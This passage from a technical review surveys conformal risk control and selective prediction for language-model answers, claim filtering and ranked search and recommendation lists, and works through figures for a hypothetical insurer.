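| Dataset | Base error rate, 3 billion parameters | Floor | Base error rate, 72 billion parameters | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| NQ Open | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, humanities | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |

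At a looser target of 30%, above its base error rate, the largest model earned a certificate on CoNLL without abstaining at all.

All six models in the study are open and have 3 to 72 billion parameters. The strongest current models make far fewer errors on tasks like these, so their abstention floors are lower, but the floors rise on harder questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. If it had answered every question and still got only 48% right, a 10% error target would have required it to abstain on at least 47% of them.

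### Guaranteeing an answer rate as well

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues object to guarantees that cover only errors, because a system can meet one while answering too few questions to be useful. The objection is fair. With the smaller model on MedMCQA, the search met its error guarantee but answered only 9% of the medical exam questions.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out the two classical versions of the problem. The user either caps the error rate and maximises the answer rate, or sets a minimum answer rate and minimises the error rate. The methods that *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reviews also maximise or report the answer rate, but they don't jointly guarantee an answer rate and an error rate.

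A guarantee can require an answer rate of at least β as well as the error level, and certify nothing when no threshold meets both requirements. β can be at most $(1-\mu)/(1-\alpha)$, where μ is the base error rate and α is the error target. With a base error rate of 24% and an error target of 10%, that is 84.4%. A company that must answer 90% of questions needs a more accurate model or a higher error target.

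Suppose the insurer had fixed its threshold of 0.80 in advance and applied learn then test to this pair of requirements. With 80 of 199 questions answered and a failure probability of 10%, the exact binomial test certifies an answer rate of at least 35%. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% as well would require at most 4 wrong answers among the 80. The insurer has 9, so the procedure would not certify the threshold. The answer rate is easier to establish than the error rate because the company can measure it on unlabelled questions.

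*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) presents a procedure for systems with two thresholds, one that decides whether to answer and one that sets how many labels an answer may contain. The procedure repeats the same steps for each candidate pair of thresholds.

1. It computes an upper bound on the average of $(L-\alpha)\cdot S$, the account in which wrong answers cost $1-\alpha$ and right ones earn α. The pair passes if the bound is at most zero.
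2. It computes a lower bound on the answer rate, which must be at least β.
3. It computes a lower bound on the system's usefulness, meaning the value of its answers minus the cost of its abstentions.

Among the pairs that pass the first two tests, the procedure picks the one with the highest usefulness bound. If none passes, it returns "infeasible". With probability at least $1-\delta$, any pair it returns meets both requirements. As in Chow's rule, the user has to assign a value to answers and a penalty to abstentions, but a bad estimate affects only which of the passing pairs the procedure picks.

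The paper also requires a calibration set of at least $32\ln(32m/\delta)/\beta$ examples, where $m$ is the number of pairs. For 35 pairs, a failure probability of 5% and a minimum answer rate of 1%, that is about 32,000. This condition is needed only to show that sufficiently good pairs will pass, and the proof of the error and answer-rate guarantees does not use it. With a small calibration set, those guarantees therefore still hold, but the procedure is likely to end in refusal. With 199 questions, 20 candidates and a failure probability of 10%, the margin in the first test is at least 0.111. With a 10% target, even a system that answered every question correctly would have an average of −0.10, which is not enough to offset that margin, so the insurer could never pass.

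On ImageNet, with 33,000 calibration images and an error target of 5%, the procedure certified answer rates of up to 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three classifiers of increasing size. A textbook version of Hoeffding's bound certified nothing, but a version that used the measured answer rate instead of the required minimum reached the same three maxima. The new procedure certified more pairs than this second version, 21 compared with 7 for the smallest classifier.

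The gain was clearer on COCO, a collection of photographs. The model labels every pixel, and the loss is the share of pixels it gets wrong. Yu and Liu required an error rate of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 10%. Their procedure found a qualifying pair in 29 of 30 random splits, with a median answer rate of 22.1%, and all 29 pairs met both requirements on the test images. The Hoeffding bounds certified no pair in any split. On a third collection, with 1,500 calibration images and more variable losses, Hoeffding's bound certified a higher answer rate than their procedure did.

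### Vaguer answers in place of abstention

The floor assumes that the model's answers are fixed. A system that can return a set of answers can also reduce its error rate by enlarging the set. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) first sets a threshold so that the system answers the required share of questions. It then uses conformal risk control to determine how large the answer sets must be to meet the error target on those questions.

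Selection can break exchangeability. If the calibration examples alone determine which scores are high enough, the new question has not gone through the same selection. The first version of the method therefore ranks the new question's score together with the calibration scores. This needs no label, but it means recalculating the thresholds for every question. As printed, the method's rule rounds the permitted number of errors up, but the proof requires rounding down, so the expected loss can exceed the target by up to $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of accepted calibration examples. This excess is negligible with thousands of examples.

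A second version sets both thresholds once and allows some probability that its guarantee fails. Its guarantee for the answer rate is looser. With 199 calibration questions and a 10% failure probability, the answer rate it can guarantee is almost 10 percentage points below the share of calibration questions accepted.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on retinal photographs that doctors had graded for eye disease on a five-level scale. Both met their targets. With a failure probability of 10%, the second version had an average loss of 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 9.4% on the retinal photographs. As expected, the choice of confidence score affected only the size of the sets.

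On the retinal images, however, the average answer contained about 2.6 of the five grades. A range from absent to moderate disease technically counts as an answer, but it is of little use to a doctor. The insurer could likewise answer every question about rental cars with "between 0 and 90 days". A system that returns sets therefore needs a limit on their size as well as a minimum answer rate.

### Reasons for a refusal

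When a procedure finds no qualifying threshold, the cause may be the model, the score or the amount of data, and each requires a different remedy.

If the required answer rate is above $(1-\mu)/(1-\alpha)$, the model is not accurate enough to meet it, and no score or amount of calibration data can help. Because the company has to estimate μ, Kotte subtracts a margin from the abstention floor. At a failure probability of 10%, the margin is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 labelled examples and almost 10 with 199. From an estimated floor of 15.6% on the insurer's calibration set, the company could therefore conclude only that it must withhold about 6% of answers.

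The requirements may be within that limit and the measured error rate still be above the target at every threshold with a high enough answer rate. In that case, the score is the likely cause, and more labels would mostly confirm the problem. The company could compute the score from repeated sampling instead of token probabilities, or try a stronger model.

When the measured rates meet both requirements but the bounds do not, the likely cause is too little data. With 5 errors in 80 answers, the insurer's measured error rate would be 6.25%, but the p-value for a 10% target is 0.18, so the threshold fails. With 50 errors in 800 answers, the measured rate is the same and the threshold passes easily. The form of Hoeffding's inequality in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a margin around the measured error rate, at 95% confidence, of 30 percentage points with 20 answers and 10 points with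 200.

In one set of simulations by Yu and Liu, the procedure refused to return a pair of thresholds in 303 of 540 runs. The 237 pairs it did return all met both requirements on the test data. These results assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Liu and colleagues study what must be given up to guarantee an answer rate when the questions differ.

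## What counts as an error in a ranked list

A reply about rental cars is either right or wrong. If a customer instead searches the insurer's help pages and gets five results, only some may be useful, the best page may be missing, or the useless pages may come first. Each of these faults needs its own loss, and a threshold that reduces one can make another worse.

### From one answer to many claims

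A long answer is a kind of list, made up of separate claims. Suppose the model writes that the policy covers rental cars abroad, that the cover lasts 30 days, that it includes windscreens and that the excess is 200 pounds. If only the windscreen claim is false, the company would rather cut that claim than withhold the whole reply. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method for doing this. A language model splits the answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The system drops the claims that score below a threshold, and the model joins the rest into a new answer.

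The loss is 1 if any false claim remains and 0 otherwise. If the four claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, the threshold has to be above 0.60 to remove the false windscreen claim, which also removes the true claim about the excess. Every calibration answer has a lowest safe threshold, just above its highest-scoring false claim. With 199 calibration answers and a target of 10%, the company sorts these thresholds from low to high and takes the 180th. At most 19 of the calibration answers then keep a false claim, and (19 + 1)/200 is exactly 10%. This is the conformal risk control rule with a new loss.

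Mohri and Hashimoto tested filtering on 50 short biographies written by GPT-4. Fewer than a third of the biographies were free of false claims before filtering, and about 80% were afterward. Filtering kept about half of the claims.

An answer with no claims left contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. This matters a great deal at strict targets, where filtering can leave many answers empty. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered the answers of GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia several times before answering. At a 95% target, only 36% of answers on HotpotQA, 51% on TriviaQA and 17% on Natural Questions kept any claims. On Natural Questions, the empty answers alone would give a success rate of 83%, even if every other answer contained an unsupported claim. Among the answers that kept some claims, 89% were fully supported, compared with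 65% before filtering.

These figures are probably worse than a careful developer would get, because the confidence score measured only how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, and each calibration set had just 30 questions. With only 30, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set. But high success rates that come partly from empty answers also appear with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

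Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore propose reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim and the success rate among those answers. They also check whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. An answer that keeps only "the policy covers some rental cars" would count toward both rates but fail this check.

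### What makes an item bad

For search results and recommendations, somebody has to decide which items are bad, and researchers do this in quite different ways.

In *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues (2022) count an item as good if it belongs in the top part of a correct ranking of all the candidates, for example the top 20%. Because this standard is relative, only two of ten candidate pages can be good with a 20% cutoff, so any list of five has at least three bad pages, even if a customer would find all ten helpful.

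*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance grades instead. A document is relevant if its grade is above zero, and the user can require a higher grade for the final list. Under this standard, a search may have no relevant documents or hundreds.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) counts a video as bad for a person who flags it. The data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people can press "Do not recommend" or "Report". Only about 29% of users flagged anything in the month covered by the data, and 60% of those flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. Nearly 9% of the users studied flagged a video on a second viewing after not flagging it on the first. A missing flag is therefore weak evidence that the viewer welcomed the video, and a bound on flagged videos may permit many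 more unwanted ones.

### Six losses on one list

Suppose the insurer's search page has room for five results, and a search returns five help pages. In order of score, they are irrelevant, relevant, relevant, irrelevant and relevant. The site has four relevant pages for this search, so one is missing from the results.

Let $b$ be the number of bad pages shown, $g$ the number of good pages shown, $k$ the number of slots on the page (here 5) and $R$ the number of relevant pages that exist (here 4). The position-weighted loss in the table gives the page in position $r$ the weight

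$$w_r = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second, then 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. It adds up the weights of the bad pages and divides by the total weight of all five slots, 2.95.

| Loss | Definition | If the system cuts pages from the bottom | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad item | 1 if $b > 0$, otherwise 0 | Never rises | 0 |
| Bad share | $b/(b+g)$ | Can rise or fall | 0 by convention |
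| Bad items per slot | $b/k$ | Never rises | 0 |
| Position-weighted bad items | Weight of bad pages ÷ weight of all slots | Never rises | 0 |
| No good item | 1 if $g = 0$, otherwise 0 | Never falls | 1 |
| Missed share | $1 - g/R$ | Never falls | 1 |

The false discovery proportion is the share of items in the list that are incorrect. For an empty list this is 0/0, so Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues use a denominator of at least 1, which makes the proportion zero. The missed-item rate is the expected share of correct items that the list leaves out.

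The next table gives the value of each loss as the system raises its threshold and the list gets shorter.

| Pages shown | Any bad | Bad share | Bad per slot | Position-weighted | No good item | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.75 |
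| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The "any bad item" loss suits cases where even one bad item is unacceptable, such as a video list for small children. Mohri and Hashimoto use this loss for claims. It gets harder to control as lists grow. If each of 20 items has an independent 2% chance of being bad, about a third of lists contain at least one bad item.

The bad share matters to a user who reads the whole list. *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation* (2024) points out that a fixed list length makes users inspect irrelevant items to filter them out, which takes a long time when the items are films. The number of bad items per slot matters more to the operator. With five slots, a bound of 5% means at most 0.25 bad pages per search on average, or 2,500 in 10,000 searches. The bad share divides by the number of items the system shows and the per-slot loss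 divides by the number it could have shown, just as the selective and overall error rates do for single answers.

A customer who wants to know whether a policy covers rental cars needs just one good page, so the "no good item" loss fits. A claims investigator looking for every earlier claim on the same car cares about the missed share, because any claim the search leaves out may be the fraudulent one.

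The position-weighted loss reflects that people start at the top, but papers also use position weights for other purposes. Xu, Ying and colleagues weight each missing document by its place in the correct order of relevance. In the insurer's search, their loss is 0.39 if the missing page is the most relevant of the four and 0.17 if it is the least relevant. The order in which the system displays the other pages doesn't affect this loss, so it cannot be used to detect a badly ordered list.

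*Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines both concerns in one score. Each relevant item adds its position's weight, each irrelevant item subtracts that weight times a chosen penalty, and the total is divided by the weight of all the slots. With a penalty of 1, the five pages score only 0.03, because the bad page at the top cancels most of the value of the good ones. If the system removed that page and moved the others up, the score would be 0.53. If it instead removed the last page, which is good, the score would fall to −0.10. Shortening a list can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on which item is removed, so no loss based directly on this score is monotone in the threshold.

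### Why removing items can raise the bad share

De Toni and colleagues bound the share of flagged videos in a list. Their use of conformal risk control relies on their claim that removing items cannot increase this share, but an example in their paper contradicts that claim.

The example has four items. D scores 5, and A, B and C each score 1. The user would flag only D. The system shows every item that scores at least λ.

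| Threshold | Items shown | Bad share | Bad items per slot, with four slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower | D, A, B, C | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Above 1, up to 5 | D | 1 | 1/4 |
| Above 5 | None | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes three harmless items and leaves only the flagged one, so the share of flagged items rises from 25% to 100%. De Toni and colleagues use the example to show that a system may have to remove everything to reach a target of 10%. They also mention in a footnote that their loss might not be monotone, but attribute this to the order of the items, which doesn't affect the share here.

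The error invalidates the last step in the proof of conformal risk control. If the threshold set with the new case included is 1 and the calibrated threshold is 2, the calibrated threshold is more cautious but has four times the loss.

In a footnote, they suggest forcing the loss to be monotone, as Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in *Conformal Risk Control*. Each list's loss would then be the largest share of bad items it has at the current threshold or any stricter one. The shortest non-empty list holds only the top-scoring item, so if that item is bad, the loss is 1 for every longer list too, and the full list of four items would count as entirely bad. To meet a 10% target, a system would then have to put a bad item at the top of fewer than one list in ten, or show an empty list more often.

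Dividing by a fixed number of slots is a better fix here because the loss goes from 1/4 to 1/4 to 0 and never rises. A common denominator also keeps a shorter list from scoring better merely because the divisor has changed, as Qiao and colleagues note about their own score. But this fix changes what the guarantee covers. If a user sees only item D, everything they see is unwanted, and the loss is still 25%. A company that bounds bad items per slot should therefore also report the average length of its lists, just as it should report the answer rate when it bounds the overall error rate.

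Methods that do not need a monotone loss can also bound the bad share itself. Examples are learn then test and the stability argument of Angelopoulos, who applies it to false discoveries in images of tumours. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) tried a variant of conformal risk control on claims in medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their search starts at the strictest threshold and stops before the first one at which the calibration average, with its usual correction, exceeds the target. Over 25 random splits, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target, and the answers kept at least as many of their true claims as with learn then test or the forced-monotone loss, often many more. This is good evidence that the variant works on such answers, but the theorem as stated does not guarantee it, because it assumes that the loss changes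 smoothly with the threshold, and the share of false claims jumps each time a claim drops out.

### Fewer bad items or fewer missing ones

For single answers, being more cautious always means answering less often, but for lists it depends on the loss. Showing fewer pages reduces the number of bad pages shown, while showing more reduces the number of good pages missed. The share of good pages missed is therefore also monotone in the length of the list, but in the opposite direction, like the share of missed polyp pixels in the tests of conformal risk control.

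Suppose the insurer wants at most one slot in five to hold a bad page and at most a quarter of the relevant pages to be missing. In the example search, the first condition allows at most three results and the second requires all five, so no threshold meets both. The insurer only needs to meet the conditions on average, so easy searches can make up for this one. But if many searches are like it, no threshold can meet both conditions even on average.

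The conflict in this example comes from the ranking, so more calibration data would not help. If the three good pages had the highest scores, the system could show only those pages, with no bad pages and a missed share of 25%.

Even a perfect ranking can include irrelevant pages or leave out relevant ones. If a search has only two relevant pages and the company always fills five slots, at least three slots hold irrelevant pages. If the search has 20 relevant pages, five slots leave out at least 75% of them. A variable-length list avoids the first problem but not the second.

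The most cautious setting depends on which loss is being limited. An empty list contains no bad items, so it meets any target for that loss, and a system can always return one. To be sure of missing nothing, a system would have to return the complete collection, which few systems could do. The example search misses 25% of the relevant pages even at the lowest threshold, because the fourth relevant page never became a candidate. A company with a 10% target for missing pages would have to improve the earlier stage that picks the candidates.

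Claim filtering has the same conflict. At the 95% target, Rehman and Yeh's system kept an average of 24% of an answer's claims on HotpotQA, 43% on TriviaQA and 11% on Natural Questions. Many of the removed claims must have been true, since 65% of the unfiltered answers to Natural Questions contained no unsupported claims.

If the insurer applies Learn then Test to both requirements and the ranking is poor, probably no threshold will pass. The insurer then has to decide which of the two faults harms its customers more.

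### Withholding an item, a position or the whole list

A system can abstain on part of a list in two ways. It can remove an item and move the items below it up. It can also abstain on the position by leaving the slot blank or putting something safe there, which keeps every other item in place.

The position-weighted loss is monotone if the system removes pages from the bottom of the list or leaves the removed pages' slots blank, but not if the remaining pages move up. Suppose the system uses a separate score for harmful content and removes the first three of the insurer's five pages. If the remaining pages move up, the bad page in fourth position moves to the top and its weight rises from 0.43 to 1. If the system leaves the three slots blank, the bad page's weight stays at 0.43.

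Even with a fixed denominator, raising the threshold can increase the error rate if lower-ranked items replace the ones it removes. Suppose a page has one slot and two candidates. The higher-ranked candidate is good but has a slightly worse safety score than the other, which is bad. A low threshold lets both through, and the system shows the good one. A higher threshold removes only the good candidate, so the bad one takes its place and the number of bad items per slot rises from 0 to 1. De Toni and colleagues avoid this by using safe replacements, which are videos that the person has already watched without flagging. The list also keeps its full length as long as there are enough of these videos.

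Abstaining on the whole list is simpler to analyse. The system gives the list one confidence score and shows either all of it or nothing. The list's contents do not change with the threshold, so $L \cdot S$ is monotone, as it is for a single answer. This holds even for the bad share, if a withheld list counts as zero. However, when the list is withheld, the insurer's customer loses three good pages along with two bad ones. The method does not work for missing items, because a withheld list misses everything.

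Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, compared the two approaches on long answers by testing their system against Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, both with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their system drafts 20 answers to each question and multiplies the claim scores within each draft to score the whole draft. It then either abstains or picks at random among the drafts above the threshold. It abstains 10% of the time if all 20 drafts pass and 53% of the time if only two pass.

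On mathematics problems, cutting claims seriously damaged the solutions, because later steps depend on earlier ones. At targets of 60% and above, the filtered solutions very often failed to reach the right final answer. The success rate of the system that kept drafts whole fell much more gradually, even with abstentions counted as failures, and the solutions it gave were more often complete at stricter targets.

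The results for biographies were mixed. The whole drafts were more complete and more helpful, but when abstentions were also counted, the AI judge preferred the filtered biographies on average. Slightly fewer of the whole drafts were entirely true. A biography with three facts removed is still a biography. Search results are more like biographies than proofs in this respect, because removing one help page seldom makes the others useless. A search engine therefore has less reason to withhold a whole list.

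A company changing a list that already works can also fall back on the existing list instead of an empty one, as Qiao and colleagues do. Their loss is the amount by which the new list scores below the old one, or zero if it scores at least as well. Their method sets how often the new list replaces the old. Halving that frequency halves the expected loss, so the expected loss is monotone in the frequency even though the score is not monotone in the length of the list.

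### What an average over lists hides

Suppose the insurer bounds the expected bad share at 5% and handles 1,000 searches a day with five results each. The bound permits 250 lists with one bad page each, or 50 lists with only bad pages. A customer who gets one bad page may not notice, but one who gets only bad pages has wasted the visit. If the bound holds, at most 5% of lists can be entirely bad and at most 10% can be half bad or worse, but it rules out nothing else.

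*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) raises the same objection about batches of selected items, such as drug candidates for laboratory tests. Standard methods bound the share of bad items on average over repeated datasets, which may not reassure a laboratory that has one dataset and pays for every failed test. The paper instead constructs an upper limit on the share of bad items in the batch at hand. With a chosen probability, the limit holds for all thresholds simultaneously, so the laboratory can look at the results before it picks a threshold.

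As a simple remedy for lists, the company can set the loss to 1 when more than one page in five is bad and to 0 otherwise. A 5% bound then means that at most 5% of lists have two or more bad pages out of five. Mohri and Hashimoto derive a version of this for claims, in which at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims must be true. Removing a true claim can push an answer below that fraction, so this loss is not monotone either. They therefore assign each calibration answer the lowest threshold at which the fraction is high enough and remains so at every stricter threshold. In their tests, tolerating some false claims saved few additional true ones.

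An average over positions also ignores how far down the list a customer reads. In the example search, 40% of the five pages are bad, but the first page is one of them, so a customer who reads only that page has an error rate of 100%. A customer who goes on to the next page half the time reads 1.9 pages on average, of which 1.1, or 58%, are bad.

If an average of at most 5% of slots hold bad pages, the first result could still be bad in up to 25% of searches, because all the bad pages might be at the top. Bounding the position-weighted loss at 5% lowers that limit to just under 15%, because the first position has a weight of 1 out of a total of 2.95. To guarantee that the first result is bad in at most 5% of searches, the company has to treat it as a single answer with its own threshold.

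De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that their loss gives every position equal weight, and they suggest adding a model of how people choose from a list. The logarithmic weights are only a convention. The insurer could replace them with the share of its customers who read as far as each position, estimated from its own records. The weighted loss would then be proportional to the average number of bad pages a customer reads.

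## Methods that set thresholds for ranked lists, and their results

Researchers have built methods that control three of the losses for lists: the share of results that are bad, the share of relevant results that are missing, and the share of results that users flag. Two other methods control how many pairs of items a model compares without human help and how long each user's list is.

### Bounding the share of bad results

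Many ranking models work by comparing candidates in pairs. For candidates $i$ and $j$, the model estimates the probability $\hat\pi_{i,j}$ that $i$ belongs above $j$. Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues average these probabilities to give each candidate one confidence score,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \hat\pi_{i,j},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates. Suppose the insurer's model compares a help page with four others, and the page's probabilities of belonging higher are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Its score is 0.75. If the probabilities were right, the page would beat three quarters of the others on average.

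The system shows every page with a score of at least λ, so the length of the list depends on how well the model can tell the pages apart. If the model cannot tell them apart at all, every score is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 leaves the list empty.

As in the previous section, a page counts as bad if it falls outside the top part of the correct ranking, and the loss is the false discovery proportion, which is zero for an empty list.

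The company chooses the threshold λ by learn then test. It starts at 0.99 and goes down in steps of 0.01, adding Hoeffding's margin to the average loss on the calibration searches at each threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the false discovery rate at the chosen threshold is at most the target α, even though the bad share is not monotone in λ.

At a threshold of 0.99, almost every list is empty, so the scan passes its first tests easily. Counting empty lists as having a zero error rate also weakens the guarantee. If 40% of searches return nothing, a false discovery rate of 30% means that, on average, half the results in a non-empty list are incorrect.

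Two misprints in the paper could mislead a developer. The formula in the introduction has the good items in the numerator, and the loop in the printed algorithm ends before its first test. The definitions in the methods section are correct.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on queries from two search engines, using a small neural network to rank the results. The MS MARCO queries came from Microsoft's Bing, and each had 100 candidate documents. The failure probability was 10% in both tests.

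| Queries | Calibration queries | Test queries | Target | Hoeffding's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 8,000 | 5,045 | 30% | 1.2 points |
| MS MARCO | 1,500 | 8,500 | 50% | 2.8 points |

Over 100 random splits of each collection, the false discovery rate exceeded the target no more often than the failure probability allows and was usually close to the target. List lengths varied widely on Yahoo and somewhat less on MS MARCO. With the insurer's margin of 7.6 points, the average on the calibration data would have to be below 22.4% to meet a 30% target.

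If only the top 20% of candidates count as good, a list drawn at random is 80% bad on average, so a list that is half bad is better than chance. This relative standard can also overstate the system's performance, because the best fifth of the candidates for a search count as good even when all of them are poor.

### Adding variety without losing the bound

Even if a list is accurate, the insurer's customer gains little from three pages that explain the same clause. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore extend the method to lists of at most $M$ items that differ as much as possible. They represent each item as a vector, with similar items close together, and measure diversity by the average distance between items. If more than $M$ items clear the threshold, the system repeatedly removes the one that contributes least to diversity until $M$ remain.

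They calibrate λ after trimming the lists, which is essential because trimming can raise the share of bad results. Suppose a search for rental cars returns five good pages and one about pets, so one sixth of the results are bad. The pet page differs most from the others, so a system that trims the list to three for variety will probably keep it, and the bad share rises to one third. If the company had calibrated λ on the untrimmed lists, its bound would not cover this increase. Calibrating on the trimmed lists counts every such page in the average, and learn then test still works because its proof does not depend on how the system builds the list.

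On the Yahoo queries, with lists of at most three items and the same 30% target, this step changed 40% of the lists and raised average diversity by 15%. The false discovery rate stayed within the bound. A looser target would allow more variety by leaving more candidates to choose from, but if it were loose enough, the system would show the most varied items regardless of quality.

The company sets the acceptable error and gets as much variety as that limit allows, just as users of Geifman and El-Yaniv's method set a risk and get as many answers as it permits. The company therefore does not have to decide how much accuracy to give up for each gain in variety.

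### Separate thresholds for retrieval and ranking

A search engine usually works in two stages. A fast model retrieves candidates from the whole collection, and a slower, more accurate model ranks them. Xu, Ying and colleagues set a threshold for each stage, and a document has to clear both to reach the final list. They set one limit on the share of relevant documents that retrieval misses and another on the weighted share missing from the final list. Lower thresholds are more cautious here because they let more documents through.

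The weights depend on the correct order of relevance, not the order on the screen. Because the loss doesn't count irrelevant documents, a system could meet both targets by returning everything. The method therefore looks for the pair of thresholds that meets both targets with the shortest final lists.

Xu and colleagues offer three ways to find that pair of thresholds. One applies learn then test, with a separate chain of tests for each retrieval threshold. Each chain starts by testing the retrieval threshold. If it passes, fixed-sequence testing continues through the ranking thresholds. The experiments used 51 retrieval thresholds and a total failure probability of 1%, so each test had a level of about 0.02%. With probability at least 99%, every certified pair meets both targets.

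Such strict tests need a lot of data. With 199 searches, the insurer could certify a 10% target only if its average calibration loss were about 2.5% or less, while conformal risk control would allow an average loss of up to 9.5%.

Another version uses conformal risk control for both stages, on the same calibration queries. It finds the highest retrieval threshold that meets the first target and still allows the ranking stage to meet the second. It then calibrates a ranking threshold for that retrieval threshold and for each lower one. The bound on retrieval holds for any number of calibration queries, but the bound on the final list holds only as that number goes to infinity. A lower retrieval threshold lets more documents through, which allows a higher ranking threshold, so the final loss can rise or fall from one pair of thresholds to the next. The search for short lists may therefore select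 a pair that met the target partly by luck.

The last version splits the calibration queries, setting the retrieval threshold on one part and the ranking threshold on the other. This gives a finite-sample guarantee, but only if the company already knows a retrieval threshold low enough that retrieval alone never makes a query miss the second target. Passing every document to the ranker would meet this condition but defeat the purpose of retrieval. Xu and colleagues estimated a suitable threshold from the calibration data, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their experiment.

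They tested all three on MSLR, a collection of 10,000 Bing queries and 1.2 million documents with relevance grades from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over 10 runs with both targets set to 10%.

| Method | Missed at retrieval | Weighted loss of final list | Documents in final list | Documents of grade 2 or higher found | Documents of grade 1 found | Relevant share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
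| Conformal risk control, shared data | 0.7% | 9.8% | 67.9 | 95.4% | 85.5% | 75.0% |
| Conformal risk control, split data | 9.9% | 9.7% | 77.4 | 92.8% | 87.9% | 66.7% |
| Learn then test | 0.03% | 7.7% | 70.3 | 96.4% | 88.6% | 74.6% |

All three met both targets and found documents of grade 2 or higher more reliably than documents of grade 1, as the weighting was meant to ensure. The final lists were long. A list of 68 keeps more than half of the roughly 120 documents MSLR has per query, and a quarter of the documents in that list are irrelevant.

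The split version has the longest lists because it uses one ranking threshold for every retrieval threshold it considers. The shortest lists then always come from the highest permitted retrieval threshold, so the method uses the whole retrieval allowance. The documents missed in retrieval also use up much of the second allowance, so the ranking stage has to keep almost everything else. When Xu and colleagues cut the retrieval target from 10% to 1%, the split version's final lists shortened from 77 documents to 68, and the relevant share rose to 75%.

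The other two versions kept nearly every relevant document at retrieval and used the slower, more accurate model to shorten the list. This suits a company that only wants short final lists, but it does little to reduce the slower model's computation. To reduce it, the company can also weigh the number of retrieved documents when choosing among the valid pairs.

With the second target at 20%, the shared-data version had an average loss of 20.06% on MSLR and 20.14% on a collection of Yahoo queries. Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to the guarantee holding only in the limit, but an excess this small over 10 runs could also be due to chance. Learn then test had an average loss of 17.2% on both collections. Its final lists on MSLR were only about three documents longer, which seems a small drawback given that its guarantee applies to the thresholds the company will actually use.

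### Replacing filtered videos with familiar ones

When filtering leaves too few videos for the page, De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with the safe replacements mentioned in the previous section.

1. It chooses a threshold λ by conformal risk control, with the flagged share of the list as the loss.
2. It drops every new video that scores below λ.
3. It adds familiar videos, which the user has already watched without flagging, to those that remain.
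4. It ranks the combined pool by expected watch time and shows the top 20.

Repeating a video is safe only if the user will not flag it when it is shown again. In the Kuaishou records, users flagged about 0.11% of repeated videos for the first time on the second viewing. In at least three quarters of these cases, the user had skipped the video the first time without watching any of it. De Toni and colleagues therefore allow a repeat only if the user previously watched more than a chosen share of the video. They assume that with a suitable cut-off, the chance of a later flag is zero.

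Their experiment used KuaiRand, a public dataset of Kuaishou records, and kept only videos that at least one person had watched more than once. This left 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million viewings. They randomly split the first-time viewings into 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. Four models supplied the scores for filtering, while a separate model predicted watch time. The results cover 10 runs.

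For all four models, the flagged share on the test data was at or below the target with both replacement and removal. Removal tended to cut more videos than necessary, and ranking quality fell sharply as the target became stricter, because few videos remained. Replacement preserved much more of that quality but still lost relevant new videos, since each familiar video takes a slot that a new one could have had. Lists could also fall short of 20 videos when a user had too few suitable familiar videos, and a new user has none.

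Of the four models, the two that learned from flags as well as from positive signals needed more replacements than the other two to reach the same flagged share. De Toni and colleagues suggest that flags are too rare for a model to learn much from them.

The screening by watch time was necessary, because the flagged share exceeded the target when the researchers admitted every unflagged repeat, including videos that the user had skipped. Requiring that the user had watched at least part of a video was enough to meet the target. Cut-offs of 50% and 100% of the video's length also met it, but they left fewer replacements, and the results moved closer to those of simple removal.

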